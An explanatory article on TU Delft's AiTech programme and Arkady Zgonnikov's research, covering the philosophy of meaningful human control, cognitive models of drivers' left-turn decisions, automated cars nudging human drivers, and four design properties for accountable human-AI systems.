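# Arkady Zgonnikov and TU Delft's AiTech programme on meaningful human control

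## What AiTech set out to do, and how Zgonnikov joined it (2018 to 2019)

Arkady Zgonnikov is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands who builds mathematical models of how people make decisions, mostly in traffic. TU Delft launched the AiTech research programme in 2018 to find out how people can keep *meaningful human control* over autonomous systems, which means having enough influence over a system, and enough understanding of it, to be properly responsible for what it does. Zgonnikov joined as a postdoctoral researcher in June 2019 and studied how drivers make decisions in simple encounters with other vehicles. He shared first authorship of the programme's main paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021), with four others. He became a co-director of the university's Centre for Meaningful Human Control when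 it opened in October 2024 (TU Delft, *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control*, 2024).

### The responsibility gap

*Human control of artificial intelligence*, an article in the university's news outlet Delta about the founding of AiTech, gives an example of the problem. A self-driving car meets a bump in the road and makes an emergency stop so sudden that the car behind runs into it. Responsibility might lie with the road builder, the carmaker, the software developer or the driver behind.

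Each of them may have a decent excuse. Human drivers cross the same bump every day without trouble. The developer may have trained the software on data and been unable to predict how it would react to this bump. The driver behind had no reason to expect an emergency stop on an open road. If all the excuses hold, the crash falls into a *responsibility gap*, where a system has caused harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it.

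Legislators can always make someone responsible, and for the present generation of automated vehicles the rule is that the driver is responsible and must intervene at once when necessary. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper on the Delft work, accept this as a start but doubt that it is reasonable to expect a "passenger" to take over at any moment. The rule is also poorly suited to the cars that manufacturers hope to sell, in which people can read the newspaper. In the bump case, the occupant would have had to notice the braking and override it before the car behind arrived. Blaming the occupant would settle the insurance claim but would not remove the unfairness.

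### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control came out of a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics objected that such weapons could not draw distinctions that the laws of war require, such as that between combatants and civilians. Some held that giving a machine power over life and death is wrong in itself, however good the machine. Others pointed to the responsibility gap that would follow a war crime or a fatal accident. Article 36, a campaign group, condensed these worries into the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars endorsed the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant.

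In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the TU Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give an account of meaningful human control. They observed that a human presence is not enough, because a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. For a better notion of control, they turned to the philosophy of free will, specifically to what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called *guidance control*. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind the decision responds to reasons across a broad enough range of circumstances, and if the mechanism is the person's own. An agoraphobic fails the first requirement if he sees somebody on the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but cannot. Somebody who acts after brainwashing fails the second.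 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and rewrote each requirement as a condition on the system.

The *tracking condition* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact, such as the presence of children near a target, if it would register the fact if it were true and would not register it if it were false. The system must track people's reasons in the same way, so that its behaviour would change to suit those reasons if they were different. Good results in the cases seen so far do not establish that a system meets this condition. The two philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without mistakes but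 was found to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same test applies to the car and the bump. Suppose the software brakes hard whenever the sensors register an abrupt change ahead. It may have an excellent record, since many abrupt changes are real obstacles, but the test also covers what the car would do in other cases. People have reason to want the hardest possible stop for a child in the road, whatever is behind the car, and a gentle one for a bump when another car is close behind. A car that brakes identically in both cases tracks a property of the sensor signal instead of these reasons, so it fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that designers can also remove the difficult situation without changing the software, for example with separate lanes for autonomous and traditional vehicles.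 On such a road, no human driver would have been following the car.

The *tracing condition* requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person among those who design or use it. This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink. In the bump case, an engineer at the manufacturer would satisfy the condition if she knew how the car reacts to bumps and accepted that people would hold her accountable for it.

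Trouble arises when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they count on the commanders. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although none of them has bad intentions, they all fail to satisfy the condition. The same thing could easily happen with a car whose developers know about the bumps and rely on the occupant, while the occupant has never heard of the problem.

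Delta's article describes tracing as "working out what happened afterwards", which is much weaker than the definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand, and that it is about more than finding somebody to blame. A data recorder could show exactly which signal set off the brakes, and the condition could still be unmet.

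Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but meeting them does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable.

### What the conditions leave open

These definitions would give an engineer little help in repairing the braking software. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. The occupant may care most about comfort, the driver behind about predictability, and the road authority about compliance with the traffic rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give some guidance for cars. They write that an automated vehicle should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. They also accept that somebody must set a reasonable threshold for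 how reliably a system responds, and that the threshold will vary with the setting, but they do not say what it should be for a car or how to measure it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later listed further questions of this kind. They asked how an AI system is supposed to recognise a moral reason, and whether every such system must be morally sensitive. They also asked whether tracing means that the system should detect whether its user understands it, or that its makers need protocols to settle in advance who may use it. Detection calls for some form of driver monitoring, whereas a protocol might consist of a training course and a licence.

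Some of the open questions are normative and can't be settled by experiment, but others are empirical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven called for social and psychological research into when drivers are, in practice, able and motivated to do their part. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, from October 2025, still describes meaningful human control as relatively vague and contested in the legal domain.

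### The founding of AiTech

AiTech began with a request from Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft. The association of Dutch universities had started a research programme on the digital society, and Luyben asked two professors, Van den Hoven and the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk, whether Delft could contribute. The two walked around the campus to see who was already working with AI and autonomous systems. They found decision-support software, robots, drones and cars that could nearly drive themselves. According to Delta, the researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when questioned more closely, most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would do.

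Lagendijk thought that plenty of people were already working on the legal and ethical questions. Institutes were issuing "thou shalt" codes of conduct, but few people were asking how to meet them by technical means, so AiTech was to work on that. Elisa Giaccardi, a professor of interactive media design, and Martijn Wisse, from the mechanical engineering faculty, joined the founders.

The plan was for eight postdocs to work on the subject for two years. They would come from four faculties: computer science, mechanical engineering, industrial design, and technology, policy and management. Each would divide their time between two faculties and a shared AiTech centre. The budget was €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties.

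Applicants had to bring a research proposal, and it had to meet three criteria:

- The project had to raise awareness of human control over AI in use.
- The researcher had to draw up criteria for what human control means in the particular case, and be able to quantify it.
- The research had to lead to a technical application.

The second criterion was the most demanding, given that the 2018 account contains no quantities. Applicants had no constraints beyond the three criteria. The founders borrowed this model from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, in which the programme sets a distant goal and researchers plan their own way towards it, competing with each other if necessary.

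Lagendijk also told Delta that he would be delighted if, after two years, the team had "four or five examples" in which it had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems. AiTech's stated objectives, given in TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?*, were to understand what the concept implies for design and engineering, to "build, test, break, and learn from" systems in practice, and to develop teaching on the subject.

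According to AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), a separate Delft project on meaningful human control over automated driving ran from 2017 to 2021, so AiTech was not the only group at the university applying the idea to cars.

### The team

AiTech had five projects under way by its first symposium, on 26 September 2019, according to TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*. The symposium's speakers came from fields that rarely appear at the same event.

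Evgeni Aizenberg, whose background spans signal processing, machine learning and the ethics of technology, led a project on human rights in AI design. He and Van den Hoven developed a procedure for working with the people a system affects to translate rights such as dignity and equality into design requirements. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert worked on estimating what people value. One of his studies, which TU Delft lists among AiTech's output, uses the ultimatum game to infer a person's relative preferences among values. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses.

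Maria Luce Lupetti, an industrial designer, uses critical design methods to encourage more responsible development of AI. Giaccardi studied AI in everyday life, including questions such as which electric car should charge first when the grid cannot supply the whole street, and how to convince the neighbours that the choice is fair.

David Abbink and Niek Beckers worked on the interaction between people and robots. At the symposium, Beckers spoke about quantifying a user's trust. They also supervised a student's driving study of *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time and each senses the other's force through the wheel. The student examined whether the driver's share of authority changes how responsible the driver feels.

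The team also worked together on the concept of meaningful human control. According to TU Delft's *Project 6* page on this work, there was some agreement in the wider debate that AI systems need some form of human control, but "divergent and often conflicting views" about what makes that control meaningful.

### Zgonnikov's route to AiTech

Zgonnikov came to these questions from mathematics. According to his TU Delft staff page, *Dr. A. (Arkady) Zgonnikov*, he took a master's degree in applied mathematics at Saint Petersburg State University in 2009 and did his doctorate in computer science and engineering at the University of Aizu in Japan from 2011 to 2014. There he studied intermittent motor control, in which a human operator corrects a moving system in separate bursts instead of continuously. In 2015 he moved to the psychology department of the National University of Ireland in Galway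 to study how responses unfold over time as people make decisions. He returned to Aizu in 2017 to study how decision-making and movement influence each other.

Zgonnikov's stated aim at AiTech was to understand how human drivers make decisions during simple traffic interactions, and to find out whether this could improve coordination between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. His talk at the 2019 symposium was about the predictability of human-AI interactions.

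Zgonnikov connected models of drivers' choices to meaningful human control in *Cognitive modeling of decision making in human drivers*, a set of slides he made with Abbink and Markkula during his AiTech period. Under the label "hot take", they argued from the tracking condition that, when stakes are high and time is short, an AI system needs an adequate model of the human to interpret people's actions correctly and identify the reasons behind them. In the bump case, a car that could predict how quickly the driver behind would react could use that prediction to choose how hard to brake.

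Zgonnikov had not yet tested this position. If it is right, it answers one of the engineer's questions, how a machine might recognise the reasons of the people around it. It does not address whose reasons should prevail when the occupant and the driver behind want different things. Zgonnikov has nonetheless described the larger goal of his work in the programme's terms, as finding ways to make artificial systems that are highly autonomous and remain under meaningful human control.

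In November 2020 he became a tenure-track assistant professor of human-robot interaction in TU Delft's Department of Cognitive Robotics. By then he had a first case to study, a driver waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car.

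## How drivers decide: Zgonnikov's modelling work from 2019

Zgonnikov argued in his slides that AI systems need adequate models of people to identify people's reasons. By then, engineers were already putting models of human drivers into experimental controllers for automated cars. To merge, for example, an automated car must predict whether the driver in the next lane will make room.

Zgonnikov and colleagues objected that engineers had chosen these models for computational convenience. Some models treated people as moving obstacles or as on-off switches. Others assumed that drivers maximise a single utility function in everything they do. A utility function is a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. In the slides, the researchers called such assumptions psychologically implausible and criticised the designers for not validating the models against real drivers' behaviour.

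### A model that misreads the driver

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested one of these models in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They rebuilt it from a well-known controller that Sadigh and colleagues had published in 2018. In this model, a driver gains or loses reward for speed, lane position, staying on the road and distance from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's driving to estimate how much weight that person gave to each of the four.

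Drone recordings of German motorways supplied 5,581 changes to the left lane. The learning procedure failed on 2,302 of them, which left 3,279 simulated drivers, each trained on a single lane change. The researchers put every simulated driver back into the situation it was trained on, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move. Only 40.2% changed lanes, as all the human drivers had. Another 26.7% collided with a vehicle, 15.0% left the road, and the rest stayed behind the vehicle ahead.

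Many of the collisions happened because the procedure had given collision avoidance a low weight. The model penalised closeness to other vehicles, but the person had moved fairly close to a car in the left lane to overtake, and the procedure could not otherwise fit this behaviour. With the low weight, the simulated driver stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle ahead.

This result supports the argument in the slides, because the model got the drivers' motives wrong as well as their manoeuvres. It represented people who were overtaking normally as people who hardly minded a crash. The test was hard on the model in one respect, since the simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which Siebinga and colleagues list as a limitation. The test also doesn't show whether a more psychological model would do better.

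### The left-turn experiment

Zgonnikov instead chose to model one common situation at a time, using what psychologists already knew about decisions. He began with *gap acceptance*, a driver's decision whether to go before an oncoming vehicle arrives or wait. The slides report results from 7 drivers, while the published study, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022), had 16.

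Each driver sat at a gaming steering wheel in front of a 65-inch screen and followed eight routes through a virtual town, with 15 left turns per route. Before each turn, the driver had to stop at a line. A car then appeared across the intersection, 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. It approached at a constant speed, which ranged from 54 to 135 km/h across the nine combinations of distance and time. Because distance and time varied separately, the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

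They analysed 1,878 turns. Drivers went first in 47% of them, and did so more often when the car was farther away or needed longer to arrive, as expected. Response times, measured from the appearance of the car to the first press of the accelerator, rose with the time gap, but they found no evidence that distance affected them. In the slides, Zgonnikov and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect of the time gap, with drivers accepting large gaps quickly, because the evidence for going is strong, and taking longer to accept small ones.

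### Evidence that adds up

The researchers explained the decisions with *evidence accumulation*, in which noisy evidence adds up over time until it reaches a boundary and triggers a decision. Psychologists had mostly tested this idea on simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a pattern is moving. The evidence in these tasks stays constant during each trial, whereas in traffic it changes from moment to moment.

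In the driving model, x is the running total of evidence for going over waiting. It starts at zero and changes according to this equation:

dx = α(TTA + βd − θ)dt + dW

TTA is the oncoming car's time to arrival in seconds, and d is its distance in metres. The parameter β sets how much a metre of distance counts compared with a second of time. The total drifts towards going when TTA + βd is above the critical value θ, and towards waiting when it is below. The parameter α sets the strength of this drift, so a driver with α = 0 would decide at random. The last term, dW, is noise, which is why the same driver may go one time and wait another when the gap is identical.

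Suppose β = 0.02 and θ = 6.5 (invented values). For a car 90 metres and 4 seconds away, the expression in brackets is 4 + 1.8 − 6.5 = −0.7, which favours waiting. For a car 150 metres and 6 seconds away, it is 6 + 3 − 6.5 = 2.5, which favours going. One second later, this car is 125 metres and 5 seconds away, and the value has fallen to 1.0. After another second it is −0.5, so a driver who is still undecided is now receiving evidence for waiting.

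The driver decides to go when x reaches an upper boundary and to wait when it reaches a lower one. Many laboratory models keep these boundaries fixed. Zgonnikov and colleagues made them close in as the car approaches, because a driver with little time left has to settle for less evidence:

b = ±b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(TTA − τ)))

Here b₀ is the widest the boundaries can be, τ is the time to arrival at which they have closed to half that width, and k sets how sharply they close. With b₀ = 2, k = 1 and τ = 4, which are also invented, the driver needs about 1.8 units of evidence when the car is 6 seconds away and 1 unit when it is 4 seconds away. The model can therefore produce slow decisions to accept large gaps, because although the evidence for going is stronger, the driver has time to gather more of it. A final component adds the time the driver needs to perceive the car and move a foot.

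The researchers fitted the model's eight free parameters to each driver separately. The model reproduced the response times of all 16 drivers and the choices of most, including some who decided mainly by distance and others who gave it little weight. Two simpler models with fixed boundaries matched the choices just as well but did not reproduce the rise in response times. The timing data were therefore the researchers' only grounds for preferring the more complicated model.

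A model with eight parameters can fit nine conditions without capturing a general pattern. To check for this, Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted their model to the group averages for eight of the nine combinations of distance and time, predicted the ninth, and repeated this for every combination. Most predictions were close to the observed averages. The worst response-time prediction was for the car 150 metres and 4 seconds away, approaching at 135 km/h, and the researchers took this as a sign of some overfitting.

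The test covered new gaps but not new drivers. The published paper derives the closing boundaries from the urgency of the task, without mentioning the failed prediction in the slides. If the researchers added the boundaries after seeing the response times, the good fit to those times is weaker evidence for the boundaries than it appears.

### Comparison with data-driven models

Zgonnikov's criticism of convenient models would matter less to engineers if those models predicted drivers better than cognitive models like his. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), which Zgonnikov co-authored, compared the two kinds on three datasets, including the left-turn data. The cognitive model was a more elaborate one from Markkula's Commotions project that combines evidence accumulation with noisy perception and each driver's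 beliefs about what the other prefers. The others were logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts vehicles' paths.

The cognitive model predicted positions more accurately than Trajectron++ and logistic regression. At roundabouts, its average error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. However, it relied on Trajectron++ to turn its predicted choices into paths. It was mostly about as good as the others at predicting whether drivers would accept a gap, but on the left-turn and roundabout data it scored worse than Trajectron++ more often than better. It outperformed logistic regression on the least intuitive decisions, where drivers accepted very small gaps or refused very large ones. Schumann and colleagues did not conclude whether the cognitive model or Trajectron++ was better, partly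 because Trajectron++ had received more detailed input.

### Nudging drivers

The oncoming cars in the left-turn experiment never changed speed. An automated car could change speed deliberately to help a hesitating driver decide. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (2024), Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues investigated how people would respond. Co-authors Beckers and Abbink had both been part of the AiTech team.

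Nineteen drivers aged 22 to 28 made 3,800 left turns in total, not counting filler trials. At each intersection, a truck pulled away and revealed an automated car with empty seats, 80 metres away and either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from arriving. The car had the right of way. After a quarter of a second, it began one of five manoeuvres, each lasting two seconds. The last column of the table shows the odds that the driver would go, relative to the odds when the car kept a constant speed, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

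| Manoeuvre | First second (m/s²) | Next second (m/s²) | Odds of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | +4 | +4 | × 0.46 |
| Acceleration nudge | +4 | −4 | × 0.88 (no clear effect) |
| Constant speed | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| Deceleration nudge | −4 | +4 | × 1.65 |
| Long deceleration | −4 | −4 | × 4.5 |

For a driver with a 50% chance of going, the deceleration nudge would raise the chance to about 62%. An extra second of initial time gap multiplied the odds of going by about six, so the nudge had roughly the same effect as an extra quarter of a second. The nudge had no detectable effect on response times. Drivers could also press a button when the car's behaviour seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". They pressed it mostly for the long deceleration, but also slightly more often for the deceleration nudge than for constant speed.

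The researchers then compared eight versions of the model. They fitted each one only to the constant-speed and long-manoeuvre trials and used it to predict drivers' decisions in the nudge trials. The preferred version used only time to arrival and distance, and adding acceleration as a separate cue did not improve it. It captured the main patterns in both choices and timing. Its clearest error was to overestimate by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds how long drivers took to decide to wait after a deceleration nudge.

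This version had fixed boundaries, which contradicts the earlier study. Response times for decisions to go no longer increased with the time gap, except during the long deceleration. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the shorter distance may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt. They also had better data, because drivers now pressed a button when they decided to wait. But 30% of the decisions to go had no usable response time, because the drivers were already pressing the accelerator before they could see the car. The researchers had to leave these trials out of the fitting.

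Instead, x had to start about two-thirds of the way to the "go" boundary in the model. The researchers think this may be because they had told participants to turn left on every trial.

The paper does not mention that, under its fitted parameters, the evidence favours waiting from the beginning, even at the larger of the two gaps. With β = 0.005 and θ = 6.8, a car 80 metres and 5.5 seconds away gives 5.5 + 0.4 − 6.8 = −0.9. A simulated driver who goes in front of a car travelling at constant speed does so because of the head start and the noise.

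Head starts also appear in other traffic situations. Mohammad, Zgonnikov and Farah found that a bias towards going, which increased with the driver's own speed, helped to explain response times in overtaking. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) returned to left turns to model how confident drivers are in their decisions. Van Waveren (2026) applied this kind of model to narrow passages in *Deciding When to Move*, a thesis that Zgonnikov supervised. In *Now or never*, Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking and response times to study merging onto a highway.

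### Reasons and influence

The claim in the slides was about identifying people's reasons, but the experiments measured what people chose and how quickly they chose. Neither the left-turn paper nor the nudging paper discusses this difference. The nudging paper comes closest when it connects the research to AiTech's wider requirement that AI systems have appropriate representations of the people around them.

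The difference matters because several reasons can lead to the same choice. Two drivers might both refuse a large gap, one because she has a child in the back and the other because he cannot judge the speed of the oncoming car. The model could describe both with a high θ, and a car that used it might predict both choices correctly. But nothing in the model would indicate that a clearer signal might help him and would probably make no difference to her.

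The head start in the nudging data is an example of this problem. It might come from impatience, habit or a wish to follow instructions. The researchers could identify the instructions as a possible cause only because they had given them, and a car on the road would not have that information.

A weaker version of Zgonnikov's argument still holds despite the objection. A car can sometimes respond to people's reasons, as the tracking condition requires, without identifying them. If it predicts that a driver is about to pull out, it can slow down whatever her reason. A model that misclassifies ordinary overtaking as indifference to crashes would make this response less likely.

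The car's designers could also use the model to influence drivers. Zgonnikov and colleagues used it to simulate deceleration nudges of many lengths and strengths. For the strongest, in which the car slows from 15 to 2.5 metres per second, the model predicted that drivers would go 98% of the time. They have not tested these predictions on people, but a designer could use the same method to find how hard a car should brake to get the response it needs.

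The speeds in the experiment show that such influence can mislead drivers, although the paper does not make this calculation. At the smaller gap, the nudging car is slowest 1.25 seconds after it appears. A driver who judged by its speed at that moment would expect it in 4.3 seconds, but it accelerates again and arrives in 3.5. Drivers who went took about 0.6 seconds on average to decide. At that point the expected and actual arrival times differed by only about a tenth of a second, so most of these drivers were probably not badly misled, though a longer nudge could mislead them more.

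Zgonnikov and colleagues discuss the ethics only briefly. They note that even mundane decisions by automated cars could have large effects once many are on the road. They decline to recommend nudges, because the signal is ambiguous, some drivers disliked it, and it may bother the people inside the automated car. They do not consider whether drivers would agree to this kind of influence. They borrow the economic idea of a nudge from Thaler and Sunstein, who require that people be able to avoid a nudge easily and at little expense. It is hard to see how a driver could avoid one she has not noticed.

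They also leave open who would be responsible if a nudged driver pulled out and crashed. She would have made the decision herself, but partly because of a movement that somebody had designed to influence it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) argues more broadly that existing strategies for coordinating automated vehicles with other road users compromise values such as safety and accountability, and that this reflects a lack of meaningful human control. A nudge might spare the automated car's occupants a hard stop, but the driver model does not determine whether their comfort justifies influencing somebody else's decision.

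## Four properties that engineers can work with, 2021 to 2023

Designing an automated car involves answering moral questions, such as whether the car may influence another driver for its own passengers' comfort. The AiTech team tried to make such questions manageable for engineers in its joint paper, *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, posted as a preprint in 2021 and published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2022. In it, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for a *human-AI system*, by which they mean the combination of people and AI that interact in operation.

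Four of the thirteen authors, including Zgonnikov, Beckers and Abbink, worked in human-robot interaction. Two were philosophers of technology, including Van den Hoven, who had co-written the 2018 account. The others came from design and computer science. The paper does not record who wrote which passage.

### The method and the example

The group borrowed its method from the design researcher Kees Dorst. They used a form of *abductive thinking* in which designers know what value they want to achieve and what principle would achieve it, and have to work out what to build. The value was meaningful human control, and the principle was the pair of conditions from 2018, tracking and tracing. The researchers brainstormed solutions, grouped them by theme and condensed them into four properties. This method produces plausible candidates, but it cannot show that the list is complete or that another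 group would have arrived at the same one.

The main example is a car that can normally complete a whole trip without help. The manufacturer advertises this ability, but the driver must supervise the car constantly and take over when it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. The driver may let go of the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

### Property 1: a moral operational design domain

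Engineers already specify an *operational design domain* (ODD) for automated vehicles, meaning the conditions in which the automation should work, such as certain types of road and weather. Outside this domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a *moral operational design domain* (moral ODD), in which the system is both able to operate and morally permitted to. They compare this to a hammer, which people can use to injure someone but should use only on nails.

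They list safety, shorter travel times and independence for older people among the reasons that the car's moral ODD could contain. These reasons can conflict. If the car can cope with the street outside a primary school when the children are leaving, that would be enough to include the street in the ordinary ODD. For the moral ODD, the designers would also have to find out whether parents and residents accept automated cars there, and weigh their answer against the time passengers would save.

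Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues advise designers to begin by modelling the things and relationships in the system's surroundings. Designers can then use interviews, workshops and past cases to find out which moral reasons are relevant. They must also keep the AI within the boundaries they have set. For physical limits, they can borrow the idea of envelope protection from aviation, where it blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe operating range.

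Moral limits are harder to enforce. Designers could try to guarantee that the probability of a harmful outcome stays below some threshold, but the researchers caution that such guarantees might not hold in the real world. They expect the moral boundary to remain blurred, because people disagree about it and much of it is hard to measure, so they want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should deviate from it.

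This property supports tracking, because a car that stays within the domain is more responsive to people's reasons. It also supports tracing, because an explicit domain makes users and developers aware of their responsibilities. It helps designers find out whose reasons are at stake but doesn't provide a rule for choosing between the parents and the passengers.

### Property 2: shared representations

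People and AI both need some picture of the task, the surroundings, each other's abilities and who is doing what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call these pictures *shared representations* if they are compatible, even if they are not identical. They should include the human reasons identified in the moral ODD, and both the people and the AI should update them as circumstances change. This property mainly supports tracking, since a car can hardly respond to reasons that it represents wrongly or not at all.

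A dangerous mismatch arises when the driver believes the car is in control but the car's software treats the driver as in control. The car in the example makes this more likely because its advertising encourages drivers to trust the automation and, without driver monitoring, its software cannot detect whether they have stopped watching the road.

Designers have to decide how detailed each representation should be. To deal with a pedestrian, the car may need only the person's position and path, or it may also need their age, goals and intentions. Designers must then choose how the car will get this information and how people will learn what the car is doing. People can learn this explicitly, through training and written messages, or from the car's movements. The car can also make a small movement to test whether a person has understood what it is about to do.

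Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that designers need to validate the assumptions an AI makes about human behaviour, and that "theoretically grounded and empirically validated models of humans" in its planning algorithms could help. They cite two works: a 2020 article by Schürmann and Beckerle on using cognitive models to personalise interaction, and the lane-change study by Siebinga and colleagues, which shows why validation is necessary but does not provide a validated model. Zgonnikov's left-turn model is not among the references.

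To validate a model, Siebinga and colleagues recommend using recordings of drivers who do not know they are being observed. Researchers should first check whether the model chooses the same manoeuvres as people, and only then compare details such as speeds and gaps. A single measure of distance could hide a serious error, because a predicted path that ends in a collision may be only slightly to the side of the path the driver took. The acceptable error depends on the controller. A model is "good enough" if the car can drive safely despite the model's mistakes. Engineers could use this as a pass mark for part of Property 2, although it concerns people's behaviour and not their reasons.

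Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider using inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind the lane-change model, to infer the reasons themselves. They warn that it is probably not sufficient, because human planning systematically deviates from the rationality that the technique assumes, and cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For example, a driver who pulls out in front of a fast car at an intersection may care little about safety or may have misjudged the car's speed, and the manoeuvre looks the same in both cases.

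A good cognitive model could reduce this ambiguity, although this argument is not in the paper. If experiments show how often drivers misjudge speed, engineers have less reason to attribute every risky turn to a taste for risk.

The paper's second example, an AI system that scores job applicants' video interviews, shows a limit of such models. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. Here people and AI need to share a representation of what competence means, including qualities such as creativity and teamwork. Employers and applicants may disagree about what these words mean, and even a perfect model of how applicants behave in interviews would not settle that disagreement.

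### Property 3: ability, authority and responsibility

The third property concerns whether people can act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering that Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

*Ability* covers the skill to perceive a situation, make a decision and carry it out, together with the necessary tools and time. *Control authority* is the degree to which the system's design allows a person or an AI to exert control. An AI can have ability and authority, but in this account only people can have responsibility. Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. (One sentence in the paper's practical advice reverses the first inequality, apparently by mistake.)

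The driver in the example has full authority, since she can steer, brake or take over at any time, but her ability is much less certain. After an hour of watching the car drive itself, she may have lost track of the traffic, and over the years she may lose some of her driving skill. If the alarm sounds at the last second, she has almost no ability to prevent a crash, but the manufacturer's terms still make her responsible. The ordering no longer holds, even though the car has a steering wheel and a brake pedal. This undermines tracking, because the driver's reasons no longer influence the car when it matters, and it weakens the case for tracing the crash to her.

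In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the public takes lost ability into account. Four of its five authors had an AiTech affiliation or had worked on the properties paper; the exception was Merijn Bruijnes of Utrecht University. Zgonnikov was not an author.

They recruited 250 people online and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time before suddenly asking the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one version, the driver had been paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either deliberately (for example, by looking for a podcast) or because their mind had wandered.

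Participants rated the attentive driver's awareness at about 81 on a 100-point scale and the distracted drivers' at about 34, as calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. They also thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. Yet they held the driver primarily responsible, and Beckers and colleagues found no evidence that lower perceived ability reduced the driver's blame or shifted it to the manufacturer. Drivers whose minds had wandered received about as much blame as those who had chosen to do something else.

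Many participants justified this by saying that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known what it required. This reasoning resembles the drunk-driver case behind the tracing condition. But most people know how alcohol affects their driving, whereas Beckers and colleagues suspect that many do not know how supervising automation affects their attention. They did not tell participants about this effect, so the study does not show whether knowing about it would have changed the participants' judgement. Most participants had also rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

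Designers can restore the ordering by improving the driver's ability or by expecting less of her. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest training her, drawing her attention back to the road, or having the car move to a fallback state. They also recommend shared control, such as joint steering, so that she does not have to take over suddenly after a long period of doing nothing. But they cite evidence that drivers may speed when the car assists with steering.

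They refer designers to human-factors research on what people can realistically do. Cognitive models could also help. For example, a model that predicts how long drivers need to decide could help engineers determine how early an alarm must sound. Zgonnikov's left-turn model predicts decision times, but for drivers who are already in control and watching the intersection.

### Property 4: links between actions and people

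Even if every driver and engineer acts responsibly, investigators may be unable to find out whose decision led to a particular action by the AI. Property 4 therefore requires links in both directions between human decisions and the AI's actions. The *forward link* requires people to be aware of their responsibility when they make a decision with moral implications, even if the AI will carry it out. The *backward link* requires that the human decisions behind any consequence of the system's actions be readily identifiable.

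If the car crashes because its alarm sounded too late, the backward link should lead from the alarm to the people who chose and approved its timing. The forward link requires that those people understood, when they chose it, how little time they were leaving the driver.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also use the forward link for decisions during a trip. If the car in their example recognises an accident and pulls off the road, it should remind the driver of the duty to help possible victims. Without the reminder, the driver might see the stop as the car's responsibility and stay seated.

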